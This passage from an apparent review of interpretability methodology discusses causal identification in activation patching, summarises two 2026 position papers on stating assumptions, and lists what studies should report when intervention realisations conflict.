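They also describe a test that would be easier to apply, behavioural causal consistency. It checks whether two low-level states with the same high-level value lead to the same behaviour. This requires only $\tau$ and an outcome, not a complete high-level model, and is essentially the comparison of two random donors described above.

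### Stating the assumptions

A precise estimate can still fail to support a causal claim. Asiaee distinguishes estimation from identification. Estimation means inferring a quantity from finite data, which confidence intervals help with, while identification concerns whether that quantity supports the causal claim at all. Two position papers argue that interpretability research neglects identification.

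Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the class of interventions it refers to, and which hypotheses their evidence can't distinguish. On their account, activation patching supports claims about the average effect of particular changes over a set of prompts. If patching a layer makes a model refuse more requests, then changing that layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that the layer is "the refusal mechanism" or what an untried intervention would have done. This matters when realisations conflict, because an untried realisation could have a different effect from the one tested.

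Joshi and colleagues also coded 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. They attribute this more to immature terminology than to unreliable findings. The result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They list three assumptions for activation patching: the patched components account for all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

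They found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of 10 papers, though six discussed their assumptions in part. They also found none in a larger set of 30, but this adds little because the coders of that set read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't have seen a section in the main text.

Lin and Liu's list of assumptions for patching also omits the one that matters most here, that different realisations have the same effect. In causal inference, this is half of the "stable unit treatment value assumption". They mention that assumption but describe only the other half, that treating one subject doesn't affect another.

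These proposals face reasonable objections. Neel Nanda and colleagues favour judging interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task predicts success elsewhere only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work on the first task and fail on the second. They are right about anyone who wants to generalise, but someone who will use one fixed intervention in one setting can simply test it there. Lin and Liu consider the objections that interpretability is engineering, that formal requirements are premature, and that authors would fill the new sections with boilerplate. They answer the first by applying their rules only to papers that use causal language. The boilerplate objection is harder to answer, since a list of untested assumptions would change little. Measuring how often realisations conflict avoids this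 problem because it tests one of the assumptions directly.

*Compared to What?* lists three responses to such conflicts from the literature on versions of treatment. Researchers can define the intervention more narrowly until its realisations agree, vary the realisation and show that the effect is stable, or justify averaging over the realisations. Stability is hard to show when the conflicts are large, so researchers usually have to choose between making a narrower claim and reporting an average over a stated distribution of realisations.

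### What a study should report

Asiaee, Kadu and colleagues, and Lin and Liu all give recommendations for reporting. Adapted to conflicts between realisations, they suggest that a study should report:

- the high-level variable, its abstraction map, the site, the outcome and the threshold for a conflict, and whether the researchers chose these before seeing the results
- which realisations they allowed, how often they used each kind, and at what strengths
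- the effects of several realisations on the same prompt, with the share that have the wrong sign, the range and the variance as well as the mean
- the number of independent donors or templates, with confidence intervals based on that number and not on the number of patches
- any search or selection, including how many candidates they tried, and results for realisations that played no part in it
- a four-point contrast if the study reuses an effect after other components have changed, and a test for unusual activity in later layers if a patch may have used an abnormal pathway
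- the assumptions behind the causal claim, and how the claim would change if untested realisations had different effects
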